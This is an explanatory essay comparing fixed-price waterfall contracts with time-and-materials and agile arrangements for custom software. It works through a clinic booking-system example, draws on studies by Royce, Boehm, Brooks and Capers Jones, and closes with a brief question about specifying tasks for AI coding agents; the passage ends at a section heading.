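# Why software development moved from fixed-price waterfall contracts to time-and-materials and agile arrangements

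## Two ways to pay for software and two ways to organise the work

Custom software is written for one client rather than sold to many. The client is the organisation that orders and pays for it, and the vendor is the outside firm that writes it. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, count a project as outsourced development when the vendor manages the work and does it away from the client's premises. This definition excludes consultants whom the client manages and licences for ready-made packages. They cite an estimate that worldwide spending on application development was $184 billion in 2003.

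Clients have bought custom software in two main ways. They agree on one price for a result described beforehand, or they pay for hours worked and settle the details along the way. This choice is separate from how the programmers organise their work, although people often confuse the two. The programmers can finish each stage for the whole system before starting the next, or build a little, show it to the client and build a little more.

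### From a wish to a specification

Suppose a clinic with six doctors takes all its bookings by telephone and wants patients to book online. The clinic's requirements are what it needs the software to do: show the free appointments, let a patient book one, send a reminder, and never give two patients the same slot. A specification is a written statement of the requirements, precise enough to build from and to judge the result by.

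Turning a requirement into a specification takes more work than it seems to. Everybody at a clinic would agree to the requirement "Patients can book online". To specify it, somebody has to decide how far ahead a patient may book, whether a parent may book for a child, how long a slot stays reserved while the patient types, and what happens to a day's bookings when the doctor calls in sick. The receptionist has handled all of these for years without writing down any rules.

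In *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), Royce estimated that a 30-page specification would be enough to buy a $5 million hardware device, but that $5 million of software would need one many times as long. He had spent nine years working mostly on software for spacecraft missions. Even with that much detail, he warned, people interpret a software design in widely different ways after agreeing on it.

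### Fixed-price contracts

Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor delivers a specified result for a sum agreed beforehand and bears any cost overrun. Suppose a vendor expects a clinic's booking system to take 1,000 hours, and each hour costs it $80 in wages and overheads. It quotes the clinic $100,000 and hopes to make a profit of $20,000.

The two sides agree on the full specification and the price before they sign, and afterwards they negotiate only changes. If the clinic realises in the third month that its nurses also need bookable hours for vaccinations, it submits a change request, a formal proposal to alter the specification and usually the price. The vendor estimates the extra work and quotes a price, which the clinic accepts or disputes. Managers in the industry told Fink and colleagues that a clause setting out such a procedure is standard, although some of the fixed-price contracts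 that Fink's team examined at a large European bank allowed no changes.

If the job takes 1,500 hours, the vendor spends $120,000 and still receives $100,000. Unless the contract has a clause for adjusting the price, a vendor whose costs exceed the price must finish at a loss or default, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* (2010), an overview of US federal purchasing law. Default also hurts the clinic, which may end up with half a booking system, so the fixed price protects the clinic only as long as the vendor can afford the loss.

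If the job takes 700 hours, the vendor keeps the difference and earns $44,000. This is why the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.202-1 Description*, part of the US government's purchasing rules as of March 2026, says a firm-fixed-price contract gives the vendor "maximum incentive" to control costs. The clinic would welcome some of the savings, such as reusing a calendar component that already works. Others come from doing less work on things it can't easily inspect. Fink and Lichtenstein (2014), in *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing*, note that a fixed price may lead the vendor to lower quality, because quality is harder to measure than cost. The clinic may not notice thin testing and tangled code until it wants to change something two years later.

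Change requests tempt both sides to take advantage of each other. The vendor can overcharge for a change such as the nurses' hours, since the clinic would find it awkward to bring in another firm halfway through. The clinic has a reason to insist that "appointments" in the specification always included nurses' appointments, because it pays nothing extra for work the specification already covers.

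### Time-and-materials contracts

Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays agreed rates for the time and materials used and bears any cost overrun. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.601 Time-and-materials contracts*, the hourly rate includes wages, overheads and the vendor's profit, while the client pays for materials at actual cost. So the clinic's vendor, with costs of $80 an hour, might charge $100.

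Here the parties settle much less before signing. Fink and colleagues list a rough specification and the daily rates, and leave the detailed implementation for later. Nobody has to negotiate over the nurses' hours: the clinic asks for them, and the vendor works on them next week and bills for the time. The clinic learns the total price when the work stops. (Parties can also put a ceiling on the bill, or price some parts of a project one way and some the other.)

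Under time and materials, the clinic pays $150,000 for the job that ran to 1,500 hours, and the vendor makes a $30,000 profit instead of the $20,000 loss it would have made at a fixed price. Each extra hour costs the vendor $80 under the fixed-price contract but earns it $20 under time and materials. Even an honest vendor may therefore be a little slower to look for a quicker solution.

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation requires "appropriate Government surveillance" of time-and-materials contracts because they give the vendor no profit incentive to control costs or use labour efficiently. The British government's *Contracting For Agile Guidance Note* (2023) adds that the client carries the risk of poor quality, and that the vendor may be tempted to sell time instead of the outcome the client wanted. A small clinic with no programmer on its staff will find it hard to tell whether slow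 progress is due to inefficient work or a difficult task.

The clinic, for its part, is tempted to put off decisions and keep adding features, since no single addition makes it check the total cost. But time and materials also makes it easy for the clinic to leave, which is partly why 18F's *Buying custom software development services*, a guide by current and former US federal employees, recommends it. If a client's priorities change or its vendor performs badly, the client can stop assigning work and keep the software already delivered.

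### The clinic's system built as a waterfall

Waterfall development is done in phases, and the client and vendor complete and approve the requirements before design, coding and testing begin. For the clinic, an analyst might spend January and February interviewing the doctors and the receptionist, writing the specification and getting the clinic manager's signature. Designers would spend the spring on the screens and the database. Programmers would write the code over the summer, testers would try it in September, and patients would start booking appointments in October.

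The usual source for this sequence is Royce's paper, although GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, points out in its *Agile Assessment Guide* (2023) that he never used the word "waterfall". His diagram for a large program runs from system requirements and software requirements through analysis, program design, coding and testing to operations. Royce did not recommend following the sequence as drawn, writing that it "is risky and invites failure", because the team first sees how the program actually behaves during testing, which comes last. If the program then fails to meet an outside constraint, such as one on speed or storage, the team must change either the design or the requirements, which in effect returns development to the start. He put the possible overrun at up to 100 percent of the schedule, the cost or both.

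The clinic's testers might discover in September that every check for a free slot has to go through the old patient-records system and takes twenty seconds. Patients won't wait that long. The clinic can either give up showing live availability, which it approved in February, or pay to redo much of the design.

Royce still held the approach to be "fundamentally sound" and proposed five additions to make it safe:

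- a preliminary program design before the analysis begins;
- far more documentation than programmers would write if left alone;
- a pilot version, so that what the customer receives is really the second attempt;
- carefully planned testing, partly by specialists who did not design the program;
- formal involvement of the customer at several points before delivery.

The pilot and the customer reviews would both have given the clinic a chance to find the twenty-second delay before September.

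### The clinic's system built in short cycles

Agile teams work in short cycles, producing working software in each and revising the requirements between cycles. The name dates from 2001, when seventeen software developers published the one-page *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001). They ranked working software above comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration above contract negotiation, responding to change above following a plan, and individuals and interactions above processes and tools, but granted that the lower-ranked items also had value. The practice is older than the name, and GAO traces some versions of incremental development back to the 1950s.

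At the clinic, an agile project starts with a product owner, one person who represents the clinic and keeps the backlog, a list of wanted features in order of priority. Each entry is a user story, a sentence or two about what some user needs. TechFAR Hub's *Contract Design*, guidance from the US Digital Service for federal buyers, gives the example of a user who wants to schedule an appointment online, which also fits the clinic. The team works in sprints, cycles of fixed length that usually last two to four weeks. Before each sprint, the team and the product owner agree on what to build and on the criteria for calling it done.

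The first sprint might produce a page that shows one doctor's free slots and a button to book them. It lacks reminders and cancellations, but the team has designed, coded and tested it, and a few patients use it. In week three, the team discovers the twenty-second delay and learns that many callers are booking for a child or an elderly parent, which nobody had mentioned in the interviews. The product owner moves booking for someone else to the top of the backlog and postpones the reminders. Under a fixed-price contract for the whole system, the same discovery would have required a change request.

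According to the *Contracting For Agile Guidance Note*, when the work proves harder than expected, a waterfall project keeps its scope, meaning the full list of what the system must do, and overruns on time and cost, while an agile project keeps to its time and cost and reduces the scope. With an agile project, the clinic could spend its whole budget and get a booking system that works but sends no reminders. Whether that is better than a complete system six months late depends on how much the clinic needs the reminders.

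Writing about US defence software, GAO says that agile development is intended to deliver working software in less than a year, whereas the waterfall approach could take more than ten. This compares a goal for agile with a bad case for waterfall, and the ten-year figure is for military systems, which are very different from a clinic's booking page.

### Payment and process are separate choices

Fixed-price contracts and waterfall tend to go together. Fink and colleagues describe it as common practice to write very detailed specifications only for fixed-price contracts and to keep them loose for time and materials. A vendor can hardly set a fixed price for a system that nobody has described. But a client can choose the contract and the process separately, because the contract determines who pays when the work takes longer than expected, while the process determines when the client has to decide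 what it wants.

MITRE's *Agile Contract Preparation*, advice from a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, separates the contract's requirements from the list of what to build. The contract might specify nothing beyond six full-time developers, while the features they should build stay in a backlog that the product owner can reorder without changing the contract. TechFAR Hub tells federal buyers that they may use either time-and-materials or fixed-price contracts for agile work. It reports that agencies have paid by time and materials for a complex electronic medical record system and a fixed price for a collaboration system built on cloud applications.

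The table gives a plausible case for each of the four combinations.

| | Full specification first (waterfall) | Short cycles (agile) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed price** | One price for the whole specified system. The clinic wants an exact copy of a booking system that already runs at its sister clinic. | One price for each short cycle. The clinic has a firm yearly budget and expects to learn from its patients what to build next. |
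| **Time and materials** | Hourly payment for building a specified system. The clinic knows exactly what it wants, but nobody can say how long the link to its old records system will take. | Hourly payment for a team that works through a changing backlog. The clinic has never offered online booking and trusts the vendor. |

The top left and bottom right are the familiar pairings. Under *Part 16* of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, a firm fixed price, as in the top left, is suitable when the buyer has clearly defined specifications and can establish a fair price at the outset.

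A fixed price per cycle is a recognised contract form. *Agile Contract Models* (Book, Gruhn and Striemer, 2016) discusses it alongside a fixed price per point, a unit for the estimated size of a feature. One sample contract from TechFAR Hub covers fifteen three-week sprints over twelve months, at a set price per sprint. Each sprint ends in tested code ready for release. Another starts with 100 days in which the client and vendor find out how much the team can do in a sprint. The client then buys as many sprints as the remaining budget allows, up to $500,000.

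This form splits the risk. The vendor bears any overrun within a sprint, because it has promised finished work for a set sum. The clinic bears the risk that the system will need more sprints than expected. If it needs twenty instead of fifteen, the clinic pays for five more or does without some features. The *Contracting For Agile Guidance Note* advises letting either party leave without penalty, so that neither can lose more than roughly the cost of one sprint cycle. "Fixed price" here means something much weaker than in the top left of the table, because the clinic knows what three weeks will cost but not what the booking system will cost.

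A client may pay by the hour, without a firm price, even for a fully specified system, because a vendor can know exactly what to build without being able to estimate the labour. The clinic can state exactly which fields must pass between the booking page and the old records system, but the vendor may not know how much work that involves until it examines the old system. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows time and materials only in cases like this, when nobody can estimate the extent, duration or cost of the work with reasonable confidence.

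How to pay for software and how to organise the work are separate choices. A firm can adopt sprints and backlogs and still sign fixed-price contracts, so counting agile teams does not show how clients pay them.

That leaves three questions. Why did clients and vendors move from fixed prices and waterfall towards time and materials and agile development? How much did their contracts and working habits actually change? And what does the difficulty of specifying software in advance imply for the work that people now give to AI coding agents, which carry out software tasks over many steps by reading, writing and running code? Someone who asks such an agent for a booking system faces the same problem as the clinic, and has to decide what to fix in advance: the result, the resources, the time, the permissions or the goal.

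## The case for writing the requirements first and fixing the price

Defenders of written specifications and fixed prices argue that a fixed price makes the vendor pay for its own waste, and that mistakes are far cheaper to correct on paper than in finished code.

### Making the vendor pay for its own waste

The clinic can't see most of what its vendor does. It doesn't know whether the firm has put experienced programmers on the booking system, whether they are rewriting a calendar component the firm already owns, or how long they sat idle waiting for an answer about the old records system. The vendor knows all this and can prevent the waste. Under a fixed price, each wasted hour reduces the vendor's profit, so it has a reason to do so, and the clinic doesn't have to monitor the work.

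Vendors' employees say they behave differently when the client pays by the hour. Kautz (2009), in *The Impact of Pricing and Opportunistic Behavior on Information Systems Development*, interviewed twelve employees of seven Danish software companies in late 2004. One firm always put its own project manager on a fixed-price job, but on time and materials the client often had to supply one. A project manager admitted to being more patient with hourly clients who were slow to provide information: "After all it's them who pay when we are busy waiting." Developers added features that nobody had ordered, which they attributed to professional pride. Twelve people from one researcher's network can't show how much money hourly payment wastes, but they had little reason to invent slackness in their own firms.

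Competition pushes an efficient vendor to pass on to the client some of the savings it would otherwise keep. Suppose two firms bid for the booking system. The first has programmers who cost $80 an hour and need 1,000 hours, while the second has better ones who cost $90 and need 800. If both add a quarter for profit, the first bids $100,000 and the second $90,000. If the clinic asked for hourly rates instead, they would quote $100 and $112.50, and the slower firm would look cheaper. The clinic can compare total prices only if both firms are pricing the same thing, which is why it needs the specification.

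The vendor will charge for carrying the risk of an overrun. INPUT, a market research firm, interviewed 65 US client companies and 11 vendors for *Contractual Approaches to Project Risk Reduction* (1994). Some vendors estimated their costs under several scenarios and added a standard margin to the most likely or the worst one. Their clients therefore pay for protection even when the job goes well. A defender of fixed prices would call this ordinary insurance, because a vendor with thirty projects can balance a bad one against the others, while the clinic has only one.

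The clients that INPUT interviewed wanted this protection. They preferred fixed prices to any other form of payment, and 94 percent named commitments to task milestones as a key strategy in their contracts. Their sales averaged just over $3 billion a year, so large companies wanted certainty as well as small buyers that an overrun might ruin. A known sum is also easier to approve. The clinic's partners can weigh $100,000 against the cost of another receptionist, but it is hard to vote on a rate of $100 an hour without knowing the total.

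The clinic has to decide what it wants before it can get a firm price. If two of its doctors want patients to be able to choose their doctor and the other four don't, they must settle the matter before anyone can bid. It is better to have that argument before programmers are waiting for the answer. *Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1979), a survey written at the defence contractor TRW, describes an order-processing project whose programmers did beautifully structured work after too little effort had gone into defining the system as a whole. Users found the result less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the manual system it replaced.

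### What a mistake costs when somebody finds it late

The engineering argument is that a mistake in the requirements is easier to fix before the code is written, when only the specification has to change. McConnell (2001) pointed out in *An Ounce of Prevention* that changing one sentence of a specification can later mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user documentation.

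The best-known figures come from Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on data about large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. In a common summary of his data, a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to correct during the requirements stage costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. On his curve for large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before delivery. The highest published ratio McConnell had seen, in a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, was 50 to 200 times for requirements errors that reached users.

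How much a client should spend on its specification depends heavily on how much longer a mistake takes to fix in testing than on paper. Suppose an analyst needs ten extra hours of interviews to find one mistake, which then takes an hour to correct on paper. If the ratio is 50 to 1, fixing the mistake in testing would take 50 hours, so the eleven hours are worthwhile. If it is 5 to 1, fixing it in testing would take only five hours, and the client would do better to start programming.

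Boehm later qualified the claim. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) says that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than during requirements and design. Boehm and Basili added "often" partly because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1. They also noted that even in large critical systems, good design can reduce the ratio by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

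*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the evidence for the effect and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. The original studies had not published their data points, and two of them did not make clear whether "cost" meant effort or money. A 2004 report on NASA projects by Stecklein and colleagues listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book rested on real project data, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

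Some independent evidence supported the claim that late fixes cost far more. Stecklein's own cost curve matched Boehm's, and a 1995 Nortel report found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing. But data from NASA's Johnson Space Center showed that certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. The older figure is still cited. In a set of slides titled *Programming During RE*, Berry (2022) puts the cost of fixing an error after delivery two orders of magnitude above the cost at the requirements stage.

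Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, at 45 organisations in six countries. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect entered the product and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it dealt with. For mistakes in the requirements, the results included these:

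| Where the team removed the mistake | Median minutes per defect | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (single pieces of code) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (pieces combined) | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

If corrections took 50 times as long in testing as in a requirements review, one that took 13 minutes in review would have taken nearly eleven hours in testing. The actual median in system testing was 24 minutes, and the differences between the phases in the table were not statistically significant. Across errors from all phases, the only significant increase the researchers found was a threefold one for errors made in planning and removed in unit testing.

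This doesn't prove that late corrections take no longer than early ones. The times varied so much that a real doubling or tripling could fail a significance test. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method built around frequent reviews, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. The teams removed 44 percent of defects before coding began.

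The data also stop at delivery, while Boehm and Basili's hundredfold figure is for problems found afterwards. Menzies and colleagues answer that the old curves already rose steeply before delivery, so a large effect should have been visible in their data too. That is a good argument against treating the curve as a general law, but a client can't use it to work out what a mistake will cost once thousands of people are using the software.

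A fifty-fold rise is therefore hard to defend for small, well-run projects, but it is still plausible for large systems and for mistakes that much else depends on. Royce described both late problems with speed and storage that force a redesign and mistakes that are easy to correct. When his analysts got their orbital mechanics wrong, programmers could fix the error with a minor change to the code. The clinic could correct a badly worded reminder in minutes at any stage, but not its twenty-second delay.

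Even a steep curve only justifies finding mistakes early, and a written specification is just one way to do that. Boehm credited the effect with encouraging prototypes and simulations as well as thorough requirements analysis. A patient trying out a rough booking page may notice a mistake that six doctors missed in a document.

### How the sequence became official practice

Royce's paper is an odd founding document for the waterfall, since he warned against using the bare sequence of steps. He did want the requirements first, arguing that once they were complete, the team had a firm baseline to return to when the design ran into trouble, and each later step narrowed the range of possible changes. But in his experience the bare sequence "has never worked on large software development efforts", and recovering from its failures had cost far more than the five additions he proposed would have.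 One addition was a pilot version, which he suggested should take about ten months of a thirty-month project. He expected resistance because customers would typically rather not pay for anything beyond analysis and coding.

*Iterative and Incremental Development*, a 1999 column in *C++ Report*, suggests that some managers may have ignored Royce's words and used one or two of his diagrams to promote a strict sequence. This is a guess, and the column gives no evidence of who those managers were.

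In June 1985 the US Department of Defense issued DOD-STD-2167, *Defense System Software Development*, a standard for software in mission-critical systems. It set out six phases: requirements analysis, preliminary design, detailed design, coding and unit testing, testing of combined components, and testing of each complete software item. Contractors had to establish "a complete set of requirements", which became the basis for judging the software's quality. They presented the specification at a formal review, and once the agency approved it, it became the baseline for later work.

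The standard was more flexible than a strict waterfall. Contractors could work on several iterations at once, each a different version of the software, in what the Department of Defense called an "incremental build" approach. The department expected phases to overlap and told agencies to require only what each project needed. The standard also included safeguards much like Royce's, such as formal reviews with the customer and test planners sufficiently independent of the developers. Its list of references contains no outside publications, so the text doesn't show whether the standard drew on Royce's work.

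Still, every iteration had to start from a set of requirements allocated to the software. Under the default rules, requirements analysis alone produced four plans and manuals, a description of how the system would operate, and a requirements specification for each software item. A cautious official who applied these defaults unchanged would have had something close to a waterfall. The standard governed the work, not the method of payment, but it left the department with an approved specification, which a vendor needs to quote a fixed price.

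### Why public buyers want a specification

Government officials spend public money and have to justify their choice of vendor to the firms that lost. If every bidder prices the same published specification, a losing firm can see that its price was higher. An official who hires by the hour has to judge which team will work faster, and that judgement is much harder to defend as fair.

Auditors also need something to check the work against. They can confirm that people worked the hours on a bill, but it is harder to tell whether the job required those hours. A specification lets them check whether the agency received what it paid for. Under the 1985 standard, a formal test had to follow a plan the agency had approved, with an agency representative watching. The agency's approval of a specification did not make the government responsible for whether the software worked. The Department of Defense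 revised the standard in *Defense System Software Development* (1988), which was meant to give the government insight into a contractor's development, testing and evaluation.

Auditors had already found many problems with how agencies bought computer systems. Boehm summarised 151 reports from 1965 to 1976 by the General Accounting Office (GAO) and found that poor planning and poor control caused more trouble than technology did. An official who read those reports would have had good reason to ask for more planning, although they don't show that fuller specifications would have prevented the failures.

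A fixed price also limits what taxpayers can lose, as long as the agency doesn't keep changing the order.

### What the case assumes

The arrangement works only if the client can afford to write a complete enough specification. Boehm thought that precise mathematical specifications removed virtually all ambiguity, but that they took longer to write and needed experts to write and read them. He recommended them where requirements were very stable and faults intolerable, as in software controlling the release of nuclear weapons. A specification for the electronics of the A-7 military aircraft, which he admired for being both precise and readable, ran to more than 400 pages. A clinic will settle for ordinary prose, which is cheap to write, although readers can easily misread it.

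The client must also be able to check quality on delivery. If a requirement can't be tested, the client and vendor can argue for months about whether the software meets it. In a 1961 paper that Boehm quoted at length, W.A. Hosier warned against such requirements, including one that a program "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic". Eighteen years later, Boehm's students at the University of Southern California were still reporting specifications full of phrases like "appropriate response".

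Royce said that as a customer he would refuse delivery until somebody had tested every logical path through the program. Such testing would catch most coding errors, but not tangled code or a missing function that the client fails to notice. Developers told Kautz that when time ran short on fixed-price jobs, they cut functionality, sometimes without the client's agreement. Some studies of outsourced projects have nevertheless found higher quality under fixed prices.

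The changes must also be few, because competition holds down only the original price. Boehm reported that requirements changed by 25 percent during the average project at one IBM software organisation, even though IBM set those requirements itself. He concluded that freezing a full specification and programming from it would not work in general. If a quarter of the clinic's $100,000 system changed after signing, the vendor would be pricing roughly $25,000 of work with no rival bidding against it. A project manager told Kautz that on larger projects a whole office may do nothing but manage requirements, and a customer who uses a new word is told it will be expensive.

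## The case that software requirements are discovered during the work

Critics of written specifications argue that nobody can write a complete one in advance, because clients and programmers learn what the software has to do by building and using it. If so, a fixed price gives the client less certainty than it seems to. Critics had made most of this argument by 1988, thirteen years before the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*.

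### The critics of the 1980s

Parnas and Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process* (1986) that nobody had ever derived a software system from its requirements the way mathematicians derive a theorem from axioms, and that probably nobody ever would. Clients don't know exactly what they want and can't say everything they know. Programmers discover some facts only during the work, and these may undo earlier decisions. Even with all the facts, nobody could take in all the details, and outside events keep changing the task. Designers also make mistakes, bring pet ideas to the job and reuse software written for another purpose.

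Parnas and Clements still wanted a requirements document before the design. They advised teams to "fake" the ideal process. Where a fact is missing, the team marks the gap and designs the software on the assumption that this part will change. When the team learns more, it corrects the document, so that later readers find an orderly account instead of the disorderly process that actually took place. Their model was the specification for the A-7 aircraft, which Boehm also admired. Testers were still using it years after the software went into service.

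The clinic's document might list the length of a vaccination appointment as undecided. A designer can work around that gap, but a vendor quoting a fixed price has to guess the length. Parnas and Clements themselves thought that nobody could estimate the work well without a complete requirements document.

In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, applied the argument to purchasing. He observed that better programming languages had made programs easier to express, but that deciding what to express was the harder task. Even with an engineer's help, he wrote, a client can't specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Buyers assumed that they could specify a satisfactory system in advance, collect bids, have a vendor build it and then install it. Brooks called this assumption "fundamentally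 wrong" and blamed it for many of the problems with buying software.

Later that year, a Defense Science Board task force led by Brooks made the same case to the US Department of Defense, which the board advises. The task force blamed the usual sequence of request, bid and contract for much of the mismatch between what users of military software needed and what they got (Defense Science Board, 1987). The department's 1985 standard allowed for several iterations, but the task force found that officials interpreted it in a way that made prototypes and incremental development difficult, and that an older directive all but prohibited them.

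The task force also found that the department had weakened the main attraction of a fixed price. If a vendor's efficiency made its profit look excessive, the department adjusted the profit after an audit. The vendor therefore had less reason to prevent waste than the clinic's vendor, which keeps whatever it saves.

The Defense Science Board wanted to keep competitive bidding. It proposed paying two vendors for their effort while each wrote a specification and tested it with a prototype. The requirements would stay open until perhaps a third of the way through the procurement, when their effects on cost and performance were known. Vendors would then bid to build the system. Specification usually made up less than 10 percent of a major system's cost, so on a $10 million project a second team would add at most about $1 million. The board expected to recover more than that later. It accepted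 that clients discover their requirements, but thought they could discover enough of them before signing the main contract.

Thirty-two years later, another advisory board studied how the Pentagon bought software and largely repeated the conclusions of 1987, as Defense One (2019) reported.

The critics of the 1980s were experienced, but they weren't independent of one another. Boehm sat on the task force that Brooks chaired, and both men thanked Parnas for his help with their own papers. They argued from projects they knew and did not count how often specifications failed. Brooks's evidence for growing software in small steps came from students in his laboratory class, and for large projects he cited Boehm.

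### Why the clinic's specification falls short

Even if the clinic's analyst writes the specification carefully in January and February and the clinic manager signs it, it will still have gaps. More work in those two months would have closed some of them.

Some requirements are things that people at the clinic know but don't mention. The receptionist never gives the first slot of the day to a patient who needs an interpreter, because the interpreter's bus arrives at half past nine. Nobody asked her about it, and she didn't think of it as a rule. *Agility and Obligation*, an article by the German software consultant Harde, notes that no client ordering a mobile phone would think to specify that the keyboard and the display belong on the same side. Even a written requirement can hide others, as "Patients can book online" did.

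More effort would fix most of this. The analyst could sit beside the receptionist for two weeks, or go through every screen with her and the doctors. But it is hard to know when to stop. Harde imagines a client with a budget of €1 million who spends €500,000 on a specification and learns, to within 10 percent, that the software will cost €700,000. The client can no longer afford it, although a shorter specification would have left enough money.

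Other requirements don't exist until people use the software. The doctors approve a page where patients can book any free slot. When they try it, their mornings fill with people who only want a repeat prescription, which the receptionist would have handled by phone. Now the doctors want the page to ask patients why they're coming. The analyst couldn't have learned this in January, even with a third interview, because the doctors didn't want it yet.

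A prototype might have revealed these requirements, and the clinic could try one before signing the main contract. But a prototype, as Brooks describes it, performs the main tasks, usually doesn't handle the exceptional ones, and needn't run as fast as the finished system. The clinic's prototype could show the doctors how their mornings would look without revealing the twenty-second delay. Six doctors trying a page for a week also can't discover what thousands of patients will do with it over a winter. Brooks noted that people who like a piece of software invent new uses for it, so some requirements will emerge after delivery however the clinic prepares.

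Features also affect each other in ways that nobody listed. The clinic wants to send text reminders and to let parents book for their children, and both features are simple. Then a sixteen-year-old books an appointment she would rather keep private, and the system sends the reminder to her mother, whose number has been on the record since the girl was four. The specification describes both features correctly but doesn't mention this case.

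A patient analyst could have found it by checking every pair of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, which would take a few days to check. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, so the checking soon takes more time than it saves. Brooks argued that a system's complexity grows much faster than its size. The twenty-second delay also comes from an interaction, in this case between the new page and the old records system. Ten more pages about the booking page would not have revealed the delay, but a day spent testing the old system in January would have.

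Finally, the clinic changes while the vendor is working. In June it takes over a neighbouring practice with different opening hours, and in July a new privacy rule requires patients' consent for text messages. An analyst writing the specification in February could not have included the takeover if the partners first discussed it in May. Berry's *The Inevitable Pain of Software Development* treats the "relentless volatility" of requirements as part of the nature of software.

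Preparation can still make such changes cheaper. Parnas and Clements wanted every requirements document to list the likely changes, because programmers can't make everything equally easy to alter and shouldn't have to guess what will change. If the clinic lists "number of sites", the programmers can avoid writing code that assumes there is only one. This reduces the bill for the takeover, but the vendor still doesn't know in advance what to charge for it. Finishing sooner also helps, since less can happen in three months than in nine.

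### How much requirements change

The best-known measurements come from Capers Jones, a consultant who also testified as an expert witness in lawsuits between clients and vendors. In *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers* (2000), he measured growth in function points, a unit for the size of software as its users see it. An analyst counts five kinds of item. At the clinic, the booking form is an input, the reminder is an output, a search for free slots is an inquiry, the stored appointments are a logical file, and the link to the old records system is an interface.

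Jones took the estimated total at the end of the requirements stage, compared it with the measured total at delivery, and spread the difference over the months between. If a system starts at 1,000 function points and ends at 1,120 a year later, its requirements have grown by 1 percent a month. His averages were:

| Type of software | Monthly growth, as a share of the original requirements |
|---|---:|
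| Outsourced or under corporate contract | 1.0% |
| Information systems | 1.5% |
| Systems software | 2.0% |
| Military | 2.0% |
| Civilian government | 2.5% |
| Commercial products | 3.5% |

Jones warned of a high margin of error. His starting figure is an estimate, so the method can't distinguish a feature that the analyst forgot to count in February from one that the clinic thought of in June. It also misses changes that add nothing to the total, such as rearranging a screen. Jones called these "churn", and in several lawsuits he found roughly twice as much churn as growth. Those projects had ended up in court, so they were not typical. His firm also sold software for making estimates in function points, so it had an interest in showing that the unit was useful.

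If the clinic approves its specification at the end of February and opens online booking in October, the requirements can change for seven months. At 1 percent a month, a 1,000-hour job grows by about 70 hours, which a normal change procedure can handle. At the rate Jones saw in the lawsuits, the changes come to about 210 hours, and the vendor prices about a fifth of the job without competing bids.

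Outsourced software had the lowest rate in the table. Clients may outsource the systems they understand best, or they may ask for fewer changes when each one requires a formal request and a payment. Jones's figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but he found that changes to contracted software were much more likely to end in a dispute. Joint workshops between users and developers cut later growth in requirements by almost half, and prototypes cut it by 10 to 25 percent. The workshop result supports the defenders of early specification, since the workshops produced a written document that both sides had agreed on.

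The Standish Group's figures on how many software projects fail, which supporters of agile development often cite, are weak evidence. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) and Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) criticised the firm's definitions and its undisclosed data. Standish counted a project as successful if it finished on time and on budget with all the features first specified. By that definition, an agile team that drops the clinic's reminders to stay within budget has not succeeded, while a vendor that doubles its estimate improves its chances of being counted as successful. The failure rate also depends on which projects are included. Jones put cancellations at about 7 percent for systems of 100 function points and 48 percent for systems of 10,000. Even a reliable count of failures would not show that early specifications had caused them.

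### Specifying according to risk

If more preparation can fill only some gaps in the requirements, the client needs a way to decide how much to write down. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988), Boehm proposed basing that decision on risk. The team works in cycles. In each one, it sets objectives, compares ways of meeting them and identifies what could go wrong. It then deals with the most serious risks, perhaps through a prototype, a simulation or a user survey. The people concerned review the results and either commit to the next cycle or stop.

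A specification written this way includes detail only where omitting it would endanger the project. The clinic would begin by timing the old records system, because a bad result could make the plan unworkable. It would then try out a rough booking page. It could leave the wording of the reminders until the week somebody programmed them.

This reasoning still favors the waterfall for some projects. Boehm recommended it where the client runs little risk of getting the wrong screens or missing strict performance targets, but a large risk of losing control of the budget. He also thought that complete specifications were the most effective way to build secure operating systems and compilers, which translate programs into a form the computer can run. They worked badly for interactive software, where official standards had pushed many projects into writing elaborate specifications of screens that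 nobody yet understood, and then programming large amounts of unusable code.

A client can also closely specify a communication protocol, which is a set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Other programs already follow the rules, so nobody's taste matters and a change of mind halfway through is unlikely. Even the clinic's system has a part like this, because the file that lets patients add an appointment to their phone calendars has a published format. A vendor could quote a fixed price for that feature with some confidence, while refusing to quote one for the booking page.

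Boehm's main example was a set of programming tools that his employer, TRW, built for itself. More than 25 projects used at least some of the tools, and those that used the full set were at least 50% more productive than a cost model predicted for traditional methods. This shows that the tools were good, but it is only indirect evidence for how TRW developed them. It is no evidence about contracts, because TRW was both client and vendor. Boehm conceded that his model still needed work before it would suit contracted software. A company can change its own plans after each cycle, but it is harder for a client and a vendor to contract for unspecified software without losing accountability.

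### Contracts that leave the features open

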